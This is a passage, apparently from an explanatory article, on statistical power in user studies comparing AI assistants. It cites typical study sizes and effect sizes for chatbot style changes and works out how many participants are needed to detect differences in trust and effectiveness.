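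Many studies are too small by this standard. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 survey in which the median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, had 20 participants. With 20 people, the chance of detecting a moderate difference is about 56% if everyone rates both assistants and 18% if each person rates only one. With four raters per assistant, as in the balancing experiment, two assistants would have to differ by about 2.4 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

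Expecting even a moderate difference between two versions of an assistant may be optimistic. According to *Mind the Style* (2026), changes in a chatbot's style typically alter trust and satisfaction by 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations. In *How many participants do we have to include in properly powered experiments?*, Brysbaert (2019) suggests planning to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which takes just over 50 people when everyone tries both versions.

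Showing that people trust the more effective assistant less is harder still, because the study must detect differences in both trust and effectiveness. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting its difference and the two are independent, the chance of detecting both is 64%. Raising that chance to 80% for two moderate differences would take about 43 people who try both assistants, instead of 34.
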